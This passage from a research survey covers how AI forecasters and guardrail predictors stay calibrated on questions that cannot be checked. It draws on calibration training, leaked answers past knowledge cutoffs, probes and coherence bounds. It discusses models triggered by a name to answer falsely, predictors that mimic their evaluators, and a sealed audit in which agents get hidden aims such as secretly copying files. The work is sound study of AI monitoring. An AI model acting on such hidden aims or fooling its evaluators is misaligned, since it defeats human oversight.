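The mathematics results look slightly better than they should, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which saved version of the model to report. They didn't use the other three test sets to make that choice.

ECE fell a long way on every set, but on GPQA the model's confidence became no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. If the model was overconfident at nearly every level, its average confidence on GPQA fell from about 78% to about 48%. It had learned only to lower its confidence on this sort of question in general, so an evaluator could trust its average confidence on such questions much more than any single probability.

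Under the same assumption, its average confidence on SimpleQA was about 35%, but it answered only 5% of the questions correctly. From mathematics to SimpleQA, its accuracy fell by 73 points and its confidence by about 43, or about 60% as much. This is much like the hard-easy pattern in untrained models, even though the model had calibration training.

One rival method in the study shows that a good ECE can mean little. The model states a single probability before any reasoning. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the method's ECE on mathematics was 0.023, almost the best in the study, but its AUROC was 0.508, about chance. Its accuracy was 61% on GPQA, 62% on TriviaQA and 5% on SimpleQA, and its calibration errors there were 0.190, 0.183 and 0.756. If these errors were all overconfidence, its average confidence was about 80% on each set. Like the base-rate forecaster, it had apparently learned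 to state roughly 80% whatever the question, which was close to its accuracy on mathematics (83%) but not on the other sets.

### Why confidence gets stuck

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, offer an explanation for confidence that barely responds to difficulty. Before any calibration training, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, and gave high confidence to most of their wrong answers. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model does, so it has few chances to reward low confidence, even when low confidence would earn more. If a model states 95% confidence in 98 of every 100 answers and 40% in the other two, only about 15% of questions will get any answer with 40% confidence in eight attempts. Wang and colleagues prove that training's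 push towards or away from any confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model already states it.

After training with RLCR, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was 39 points less accurate on a hard mathematics set than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is an extra stage of training before the reinforcement learning. The model attempts each training question 50 times, and each attempt gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the result of that attempt. If 30 of the 50 attempts were right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target is still 60%. The researchers use equal numbers of examples for each target value, so the model practises the whole range of probabilities. They also train it to state low confidence after its own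 wrong answers, without training it to imitate the faulty reasoning.

All the training questions were mathematical. The table gives the ECE on easier and harder mathematics and on other subjects.

| Test questions | Accuracy, after both stages | Before training | RLCR alone | CalibSFT, then RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 90% | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
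| Harder mathematics (MinervaMath) | 52% | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 66% | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| General reasoning (LiveBench) | 42% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Facts about people and things (PopQA) | 21% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Web search questions (WebQuestions) | 25% | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

The largest remaining calibration errors are on sets where the model is usually wrong. On PopQA it was right 21% of the time and, if its calibration error was all overconfidence, about 53% confident on average. After both stages, ECE averaged 0.086 on eight mathematics sets and 0.182 on eight sets from other subjects, down from 0.344 and 0.469 for the untrained model. An evaluator who assumed the mathematics figure held for other subjects would have underestimated their error by about half.

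CalibSFT without the reinforcement learning raised the model's ECE on school mathematics from 0.03 to 0.31. The model answered 95% of these questions correctly, so it must have been severely underconfident. The balanced examples probably caused this, since they contained as many low targets as high ones. Reinforcement learning afterwards repaired the problem, which was possible because the school mathematics questions resembled the ones the checker could mark. Nobody could make the same repair on questions without answers.

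### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

Developers can also correct a model's probabilities with a formula, without changing the model, as in Dawid's suggestion that a user read one forecaster's 30% as 20%. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) tested how well such corrections work on questions from a new source. They fitted the corrections on questions about future events from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on events. They then applied the corrections, without refitting them, to 3,208 questions from another market, Kalshi.

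Two of the corrections are standard methods for converting each stated probability into a corrected one. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. Isotonic regression fits a step function that can have any number of steps but never decreases. Each method gives every 80% forecast the same corrected value, whatever the question.

The third is the researchers' own Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, a small language model that takes the question and the original forecast as input, so it can correct an 80% forecast about an election differently from an 80% forecast about a court case. It outputs a range of possible probabilities for the event, with a weight on each, and the weighted average is the new forecast. It learns from outcomes and from the spread of human forecasts on the same questions.

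The table shows the ECE for forecasts by a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. The last row is for a version of the model that other researchers had trained to forecast, with a proper scoring rule as the reward.

| Method | New questions from Metaculus and Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.141 |
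| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.046 | 0.059 |
| Model trained to forecast | 0.046 | 0.159 |

The standard corrections improved calibration on new questions from the familiar platforms but worsened it on Kalshi. Platt scaling raised the Brier score on Kalshi from 0.238 to 0.251, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

The model's uncorrected forecasts were on the right side of 50% for about 80% of the Metaculus and Polymarket questions but only about 60% of the Kalshi questions, even though all three sites ask about future public events. A formula for how far to trust the model, fitted to the first group, was therefore wrong for the second. Detecting this required 3,208 resolved questions. An evaluator with some resolved Kalshi questions could refit the formula, but no one can do this for questions that never resolve.

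Dai and colleagues don't show which feature of their calibrator kept it accurate on Kalshi. People can forecast questions that never resolve, so human forecasts could provide training data where answers are missing. But a calibrator trained only on those forecasts would learn what people expect, and nothing would correct it where they are wrong.

### Reading the answer from the network

All of these methods use the probabilities that a model states, which an evaluator simulator gets wrong. Researchers can try to bypass the stated probabilities by training a probe on the network's activations. The impossibility theorem does not cover probes, because it applies only to training that depends on behaviour alone.

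Alex Mallen and colleagues designed their "quirky" language models for experiments of this kind. They fine-tuned the models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. They could then train a probe on easy questions with truthful answers and test it on harder questions that the model answered falsely because the prompt mentioned Bob. This closely imitates the problem of trusting a predictor on uncheckable questions, because the probe has to identify the truth on questions where it has no labels to learn from and the model's own output is misleading.

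Each probe's score was the share of the gap between truthful and untruthful output that it closed. Suppose the model's output separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.9 in ordinary prompts and 0.1 in Bob's. A probe with an AUROC of 0.7 in Bob's prompts closes 75% of the gap. In the expanded study, which has twelve datasets, the best type of probe closed 89% of the gap overall and 75% on questions harder than those it had trained on.

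This is good evidence that a network can contain a usable representation of the truth while its output is false, and that a probe trained on easy cases can often find it in harder ones. But the experimenters made the models misleading by adding a simple rule, triggered by a name, to networks that had already learned the right answers. If a model had instead learned to answer as its evaluators would, it might not represent the truth as separately from its output. The score also measures only ranking, not whether the probe's probabilities are calibrated.

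Probes have done worse when the subject changes. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained one to predict whether their Llama model's trivia answers were right. On trivia it was the best-calibrated method they tested, with an ECE of 0.019. On medical questions its ECE was 0.210, and on common-sense questions 0.482, worse than the untrained model's stated confidence. Its AUROC there was about 0.55 and 0.54, hardly better than guessing. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the models weren't giving false answers in response to purpose-built cues, and the test changed the subject instead of the difficulty. But it suggests that a probe can learn signs of correctness that are specific to one kind of question.

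### What carries over, and how far

For the calibration studies, the table compares gains on the training subject with gains on other subjects. It gives the share of the original ECE that training removed and the rise in AUROC.

| Study and model | ECE removed, training subject | ECE removed, other subjects | AUROC gain, training subject | AUROC gain, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 93% | None on one set, 74% on the other | 0.27 | 0.10 and 0.16 |
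| Finlay and colleagues, 7 billion | 87% | 59% to 78% | 0.16 | 0.00 to 0.08 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30 billion | 84% | 55% to 90% | 0.19 | 0.09 to 0.26 |
| Wang and colleagues, 8 billion, RLCR alone | 58% | 34% on average | 0.10 | 0.04 on average |
| Wang and colleagues, 8 billion, both stages | 75% | 61% on average | 0.14 | 0.06 on average |

Improvements in calibration usually carry over better than improvements in ranking, but part of that advantage comes from a general drop in confidence. The untrained models were overconfident on nearly every set, so any training that lowers confidence across the board will reduce the ECE on most of them. Lowering every probability by the same amount can't change the AUROC, so a gain in AUROC is better evidence that a model has learned to recognise its own mistakes. Gains in AUROC did reach other subjects in most cases, but they were smaller there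 than on the training subject in all but one comparison.

Accuracy is less predictable. When Finlay and colleagues rewarded their larger model for correct mathematics alone, its accuracy rose by 8 points on mathematics, 6 on GPQA and 5 on TriviaQA. When Wang and colleagues used the same kind of training, accuracy rose by 5 points on mathematics and by an average of under 2 points on seven of their eight other test sets. On the eighth, LiveBench, it fell from 53% to 29%.

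These studies don't share a common measure of how far the test questions are from the training questions, but their results are fairly consistent. Accuracy gains from fine-tuning on a narrow band of difficulty hold mainly for questions of nearly the same difficulty. Models trained to state their confidence still do so usefully on other subjects where they get a fair share of the answers right, but are far too confident where they get few right. A fixed correction formula can fail when the same sort of question comes from a different website. The models that researchers trained to state calibrated probabilities had at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones might transfer better, as the 30-billion-parameter model did on GPQA.

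An evaluator can't judge how well calibrated a model will be on other subjects from its calibration on the training subject. Finlay and colleagues showed this by swapping the targets for their two probabilities, so that the one stated before reasoning had to match the single attempt and the one stated afterwards had to match the success rate. On mathematics, the swapped version of the smaller model was slightly better calibrated than the original, with an ECE of 0.024 against 0.028. On the unfamiliar questions in SimpleQA, it was much worse, with an ECE of 0.529 against 0.296.

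## Questions that could not be checked when asked and were resolved later

Even when answers are withheld from fine-tuning, they may have appeared in the model's pretraining data. A stricter test is to ask a question before anyone knows the answer, record the predictor's probability, and score it once the answer is known. Until then, nobody can correct the predictor on that question or train it on the answer.

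### Knowledge cutoffs and leaked answers

Waiting for answers takes time, and developers may have replaced the model by the time the answers arrive. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) describes a shortcut that uses the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. If the data end in January and an election took place in March, researchers can ask the model in June who will win and score its forecast at once. They have to restrict its internet access, or it could look up the result.

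The shortcut fails for events before the cutoff, because the model may remember what happened. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this problem in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* by giving nine models yes/no questions from Metaculus tournaments. About 200 of the questions had resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, and about 275 resolved after the latest.

| Average Brier score | Resolved before every cutoff | Resolved after every cutoff |
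|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Human forecasters on Metaculus | 0.232 | 0.243 |

The human scores come from forecasts made in the first two weeks after each question opened, so people didn't have the benefit of hindsight. People found the old and new questions about equally hard. The models seemed far better than people on the old questions, but on the new ones they did no better than people and barely beat a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25.

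Li and colleagues followed two models quarter by quarter, and each got worse at its own cutoff. GPT-5.1's Brier score rose by about 0.13 after September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by about 0.17 after January 2025. If the late questions had been harder for models in some way that didn't affect people, both models should have got worse from the same date. On questions from the last three months of 2024, which fall between the two cutoffs, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that were new to both (0.21 against 0.23). Fresher background knowledge could give DeepSeek-V3.2 some advantage, but we would expect that to fade gradually instead of ending at the cutoff. Li and colleagues accept that some difference in difficulty may remain.

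Telling the models to use only what was known before January 2023 closed 48% of the gap between old and new questions. Even with this instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and mentioned the later ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments. In the reasoning models, 98.8% of explanations contained no reference to later events, yet those models had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.097 against 0.067).

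A reliability diagram drawn from questions resolved before the model's training cutoff would largely measure memory. Results on questions resolved after the cutoff are the relevant ones for uncheckable questions, because the training text doesn't contain the answers to either kind.

### Calibration on new events

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that all resolved after 1 October 2025, the latest cutoff date among the models. The published expected calibration errors range from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, but a scoring problem probably inflates most of them.

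Nel asked each model for a yes or no answer and for its confidence that the answer was "yes". A model that was 90% sure of "no" should have written 10%. GPT-5.2 wrote 50% or more on 299 of the 300 questions. Only 40% of the questions resolved "yes", so it would have been right about 40% of the time if it had meant those numbers as probabilities of "yes". Its answers were right 65% of the time, so it must often have answered "no" and written how sure it was of "no". The ECE calculation then treated that number as the probability of "yes". Three of the other models show the same mismatch to a smaller degree, while Claude Opus 4.5 mostly followed the instructions.

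Nel's figures for average confidence avoid this problem because both "90%" and "10%" count as 90% confidence in the more likely answer. The overconfidence figures in the table come from these averages.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 points | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 points | 0.284 |
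| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 points | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 points | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 points | 0.297 |

Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, so Claude Opus 4.5's overconfidence could be due to chance, but the other models' could not. The models were about as overconfident as the eleven older models that Michael and colleagues tested on ordinary questions, where the average gap was 9 points. The published results don't include enough detail to calculate the true ECEs, but they are at least as large as the overconfidence figures.

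Calibration also seems to vary by subject. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions about events from the first seven months of 2025, 25 on each of six topics. GPT-5's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.09 on geopolitics, 0.17 on politics, 0.20 on both finance and entertainment, 0.23 on technology and 0.26 on sports. However, 25 questions are too few to rank topics reliably. A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose 25 forecasts were all near 70% and were split into five groups of five would have an ECE of about 0.17 by chance.

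GPT-4.1's results in the same study can't be right as they stand. It answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had been on the same side of 50% as its answers, the squared error would have been at most 0.25 for each correct answer and 1 for each wrong one, so the Brier score could have been at most 0.34. Its confidence in "no" was apparently scored as a probability of "yes", as in Nel's study.

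Karkar and Chopra then gave the models news articles from before each question opened. GPT-5's expected calibration error fell on finance (from 0.20 to 0.14) and politics (from 0.17 to 0.12) but rose on geopolitics (from 0.09 to 0.16) and technology (from 0.23 to 0.30). One model had correctly expected applications to an academic programme called MATS to open in March, but changed its answer to "no" after reading articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials.

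### The systems of late 2026

Forecasting systems have improved quickly since those studies. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting contests, still outperformed every model on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, which require judging one-off events, not just extending a data series.

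The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust for differences in question difficulty, and it says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the old baseline in *Not So Fast*. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the company quotes a superforecaster who adds that if developers submit enough systems, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

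Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems in a live contest by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested individual models instead of specially built systems. The models answered 287 questions as of 1 July 2026 and could search only material published before then. The leading group, which included proprietary models and two open-weight ones, had Brier scores of about 0.18. On 54 questions also traded on Polymarket, the best models did about as well as the market price. Despite these good overall scores, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50% on roughly a quarter of all the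 questions.

Most of these questions are about what will happen, whereas a guardrail has to compare two possible futures. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from November 2026, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now using a strategy game, Freeciv, to study forecasts of causes. Researchers can repeatedly reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, which lets them observe both futures and check counterfactuals, although only inside the game.

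### Scientific findings and open conjectures

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built questions from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. In some questions, a model had to say whether a stated advance would happen by a certain date. In others, it had to choose which of four approaches would achieve the advance.

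On multiple-choice questions about events after their cutoffs, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right approach 79% and 70% of the time, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) of only 0.033 and 0.022. On the yes/no questions, all six models were right between 45% and 53% of the time, about the same as guessing, and their ECEs ranged from 0.16 to 0.31. Both sets of questions come from the same scientific events, so this is a clear case of selective miscalibration. An evaluator who had checked only the multiple-choice answers would have concluded that two of the models were excellent forecasters of science. A guardrail's question about harm is closer to the yes/no format, because it doesn't come with a list of outcomes, one of which is certain to occur.

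A weakness of the yes/no questions is that Wu and colleagues made some of them by altering a real finding, and the answer "no" assumes that nobody achieved the altered version. The questions weren't impossible, though. In a comparison on 100 advances in AI, people given the same evidence as GPT-4o answered 73% of the yes/no questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered 52.5% correctly. But the people took part after many of the events had happened, and the researchers relied on them to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o was also one of the oldest models in the study.

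Unlike in the Metaculus study, the models did almost as badly on yes/no questions from before their cutoffs as on later ones, possibly because they had seen little about each finding. In the study by Li and colleagues, the models' remaining advantage on old questions was about 0.11 for geopolitics, which the press covers heavily, and only 0.01 for business figures.

A predictor can also be badly wrong about its own abilities. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It stated a probability for each on 12 August 2026, and the researchers had it work on them until 1 September. They left out 13 that were already settled or had no clear true-or-false meaning.

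| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60% to 69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70% to 79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80% to 89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The model's average stated chance of settling a conjecture was 61.7%, but it settled only nine of the 87 it chose (10.3%), and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513. Part of this gap comes from letting the model choose the problems, since it would have listed those whose difficulty it underestimated and left out those whose difficulty it overestimated. Its probabilities still helped distinguish the conjectures it could settle from those it couldn't, with an AUROC of 0.71.

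A low ECE can be just as misleading when the event is rare. In *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026), six language models judged candidate targets for new drugs and had ECEs between 0.04 and 0.13. One of them, Qwen 3-8B, almost never assigned any probability to "yes". Its ECE was 0.09 because 9% of the candidates were positive. Likewise, if 1% of proposed actions do harm, a guardrail that always predicts a 0% chance of harm has an ECE of 0.01.

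### Facts that rarely appear in the training data

Rare facts fall between famous events and events that no text mentions. In a 2023 study, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted the pretraining documents relevant to each of a set of trivia questions. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around ten thousand.

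Larger models are more accurate on rare facts, but the gain is slow. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises research showing that this accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size adds about the same number of points. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) concludes that failures on rarely mentioned facts have persisted as models have grown. In *Anchored Decoding* (2026), biographies written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model contained a smaller share of correct claims when their subjects were rare names.

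A calibrated model would be less confident where it is less accurate. The evidence suggests that models do this only partly. Even after calibration training, the model tested by Wang, Luo and colleagues was poorly calibrated on the obscure facts in PopQA. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on rare diseases and found an expected calibration error of 0.42 on the less rare ones and 0.73 on the rarest. On the rarest, the model usually gave its own wording a higher probability when the answer was wrong than when it was right (an AUROC of 0.36, down from 0.79), so abstaining when this probability was low would have kept a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. The study grouped diseases by rarity, which is only a rough guide to how often they appear in the training text.

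These results would apply directly to uncheckable questions if the predictor had to recall the answers. An obscure person's birthday can't be worked out from general knowledge, but a predictor with a good theory of how people behave may be able to infer an employee's motive. Results on rare facts therefore show that a model may not notice when it lacks knowledge, but they are weaker evidence about how well it infers.

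### Forecasts scored after decades

Human forecasters provide the only long-range record. Their accuracy declines as the horizon lengthens, even over months. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

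In 2023, Philip Tetlock and colleagues published a study scoring forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. The experts had estimated the chances that certain changes would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years, including whether countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whether borders would move. The last forecasts came due in 2022. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts reached further ahead on the topics where specialists had no advantage at short range.

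This is encouraging for an evaluator who can check only the short-range answers, because the short-range results indicated on which subjects the forecasts would hold up better later. But the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, which are easier to forecast far ahead. A single upheaval such as the break-up of the Soviet Union can move many borders at once, so there were far fewer independent tests than forecasts. The forecasts also came from human experts, not AI systems, and an AI system that made 25-year forecasts today would be obsolete long before anyone could score them.

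According to Astral Codex Ten, the ideal experiment would be to remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI system and ask it to forecast from there. Instructing models to ignore what they know has not worked, which suggests that developers would have to train such a system only on old text.

### Late answers and answers that never come

Most of these studies leave out the questions that would be hardest for a guardrail. Wang, Wang and Deng dropped every question whose outcome they couldn't establish. Karkar and Chopra filtered about 10,000 questions down to 392. Wu and colleagues used only advances whose outcomes were definite. This filtering is sensible for a test, but it means nobody scored a forecast about whether someone was lying or whether a cancelled project would have failed.

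The excluded questions may also be hard because they lack reliable base rates. According to Astral Codex Ten, the usual winning strategy in forecasting is to take a base rate from historical data and adjust it slightly for the present case. An election forecaster can look up how often incumbents won, but most earlier questions about hidden motives were never resolved.

Forecasters can do badly when history is a poor guide. The same post reports that the best human and AI forecasters underestimated AI progress every year. It cites a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. It adds that if advances in AI are correlated, several years of errors may amount to one large mistake, and the same forecasters may do better in future.

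Evaluators could approximate a test on uncheckable questions by collecting forecasts about secrets, some of which will later be revealed. Scandals and confessions are a poor source of answers because they make a question's chance of being resolved depend on its answer. Government archives that open after thirty years, whatever they contain, would give a fairer sample, but that is too long to wait to evaluate a predictor already in use.

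### A sealed test

Evaluators don't need to wait if somebody already knows the answers and keeps them secret. In a sealed test, neither the predictor nor the people who train it can see the answers until the predictor has given its final probabilities. First Proof, a set of ten unpublished mathematics problems that Khaitan and colleagues mention, meets the main requirement because only the people who wrote the problems knew the solutions.

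In a sealed test of a guardrail, an outside auditor could set up 200 AI agents and flip a coin for each one to decide whether it gets a hidden aim, such as secretly copying files. The auditor records the assignments in a file that the predictor's developers never see. The predictor reads each agent's logs and estimates the probability that the agent has a hidden aim, and human reviewers judge the same logs. After both have submitted their answers, the auditor scores them against the file.

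The cases the reviewers got wrong are the most informative. Suppose they misjudge 50 of the 200 agents. A predictor that simulates the reviewers and gives 90% to whatever they would say has a Brier score of 0.81 on those 50, while a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. An honest predictor could also do badly on them if the logs were misleading, but a predictor that scored below 0.25 on them could not have been copying the reviewers' judgments.

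Keeping the answers from the trainers matters as much as keeping them from the predictor. Suppose developers have 20 saved versions of a predictor, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and they choose the one that does best on 100 test questions. If the versions' errors are independent, the chosen version will score about 79% on average, because the selection has turned the test into another set of checked questions. Even if the auditor reports only a score, developers can use it to select a version, so the auditor would need new cases for each round.

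Because the auditor knows every assignment, the record doesn't depend on which agents get caught. But the experimenter assigns the aims, and an agent given an aim might leave clearer traces in its logs than one that developed its aim during training and learned to conceal it.

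## Testing probabilities against one another for coherence

A sealed test needs somebody who knows the answers, but an evaluator can compare a predictor's probabilities with one another even when nobody does. For example, a predictor might give a 60% chance that an AI agent intends to copy secret files and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that it doesn't. These probabilities add up to 120%, so the evaluator can tell that at least one is wrong without learning anything about the agent.

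### A bet the forecaster is sure to lose

The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that contradictions of this kind always expose a forecaster to a sure loss. Suppose a forecaster states probabilities for a finite set of events and will take either side of a bet at those odds. A Dutch book is a set of these bets on which the forecaster loses money whatever happens. The theorem, as stated in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), is that no Dutch book exists if and only if some probability distribution over the possible outcomes gives every event its stated probability.

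A bettor can build a Dutch book against the forecaster above by selling it two tickets. One pays $1 if the agent intends to copy the files, and the other pays $1 if it doesn't. The forecaster gave each outcome 60%, so it values each ticket at 60 cents and pays $1.20 for the pair. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the forecaster loses 20 cents either way. If it had given each outcome 40%, the bettor would have bought both tickets from it for 80 cents and collected $1.

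The 20 cents also measures error. Suppose the forecaster gives the same two answers about each of 100 agents. If 60 of them intend to copy the files, the first answer is exactly right and the second is 20 points too high, because only 40 don't intend to. If 50 do, each answer is 10 points too high. However many intend to, the two errors add up to at least 20 points, or 0.2.

An evaluator can even improve the answers without knowing the truth. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an older proof that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent set reduces the total squared error, whatever the truth turns out to be. In the example, the nearest coherent answers are 50% and 50%. Moving to them changes the squared errors from 0.16 and 0.36 to 0.25 and 0.25, so the total falls from 0.52 to 0.50. The gain is small, and one of the two answers gets worse.

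Coherence doesn't require accuracy, as Kadane stressed in his comment on Dawid's theorem. A weather forecaster that always swaps "wet" and "dry" gives a 10% chance of rain when the true chance is 90%, but its forecasts still obey the laws of probability. Coherence tests can therefore show that a predictor is miscalibrated but never that it is calibrated. A predictor that simulates its evaluators also passes these tests if the evaluators' opinions are consistent.

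### From incoherence to a bound on calibration error

Suppose a predictor answers a question and its opposite about many cases, with average probabilities *c*₁ and *c*₂, and the first statement is true in a share *a* of the cases. Whatever *a* is,

½|*c*₁ − *a*| + ½|*c*₂ − (1 − *a*)| ≥ ½|*c*₁ + *c*₂ − 1|.

Suppose a predictor gives probabilities for a set of statements and, separately, for their negations. The expected calibration error (ECE) on each set, calculated here from the probability given to the statement itself, is at least the gap between the average probability and the fraction of statements that are true. Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so the average of the two ECEs is at least half the amount by which the two average probabilities miss summing to 1. If both average 80%, this lower bound is 0.3, and the evaluator can calculate it without knowing any of the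 answers.

Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, proves a stronger result for any bundle of logically related questions about the same case. Kato considers a bettor who may bet on every question at the predictor's odds, up to a fixed stake, and who always receives the payout from whichever outcome is worst for them. The bettor must choose each stake using only the stated probability for that question. The bettor's largest average profit equals the smallest average ECE the predictor could have under any pattern of true answers, so no method could prove a larger error from the same information.

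The theorem requires a finite number of combinations of stated probabilities, and the evaluator must know how often each one occurs. The evaluator must also have the logical relations between the questions right. If two questions look like opposites but leave room for a third possibility, the bound may wrongly indicate that a calibrated predictor is miscalibrated.

A predictor can contradict itself on individual cases and still be calibrated. Suppose half of a set of agents are hiding something. Asked whether an agent is hiding something, the predictor always answers correctly, with 0% or 100%. Asked whether the same agent is hiding nothing, it always says 50%. Its two answers add up to 50% or 150%, yet its answers to each question are perfectly calibrated. Kato's small example, which the table presents as 100 agents, mixes such cases with others.

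| Number of agents | "Hiding something" | "Hiding nothing" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 25 | 100% | 50% | 150% |
| 25 | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| 25 | 100% | 25% | 125% |

Both columns average 50%, so the simple bound is zero. The smallest possible error occurs if the first column is always right. The 50% answers are then calibrated, because 25 of those 50 agents are hiding nothing, but the 75% answers should have been 100% and the 25% answers should have been 0%. The second question's ECE is therefore 0.125 and the first question's is 0, for an average of 1/16. Averaging the distance from coherence case by case would give 3/16, three times the smallest average ECE these answers allow.

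The bound doesn't show which answer is wrong. When both averages are 80%, the answers to the first question may be perfectly calibrated and those to the second off by 60 points, or the reverse. Kato proves that asking more questions never fixes this by itself, because for any one question, some pattern of true answers would make the predictor perfectly calibrated on it. This is a problem for a guardrail, which acts on a single probability. If it gives a plan a 2% chance of harm and a 90% chance of no harm, the two probabilities are inconsistent, but the 2% may be correct.

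The exact bound can also change a lot when the predictor's answers change slightly. For the first two rows of the table alone, the bound is zero. If the predictor said 49.9% in the first row and 50.1% in the second, the bound would jump to about 0.25, because the second answer would now distinguish the two groups of agents. Rounding to whole percentages would return it to zero. Kato therefore derives a more stable bound by not letting the bettor change stakes sharply between nearby probabilities. This bound is often smaller, but it is positive whenever the exact one is.

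Kato tested the steadier bound in a preregistered study of four predictors that sort texts by topic. Each predictor gave twelve probabilities for each news story. Four came from a multiple-choice question about the topic, and eight came from asking separately whether the story was about each topic and whether it was not. The study used two collections of texts. Seven of the eight combinations of predictor and collection qualified for the main test, and all seven bounds were positive, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194. Jev, a commercial model, had the lowest bound. Its developer described it as calibrated but advised customers not to expect separate answers to add up.

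Kato also estimated the actual errors from the true topics. The bounds were between about half and nine tenths of those estimates, so in these tests incoherence revealed much of the miscalibration. A predictor with equally large errors but coherent answers would have had a bound of zero.

### Ten checks on language models

These bounds give a minimum for the calibration error. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked whether coherence can also indicate which of several models forecasts best.

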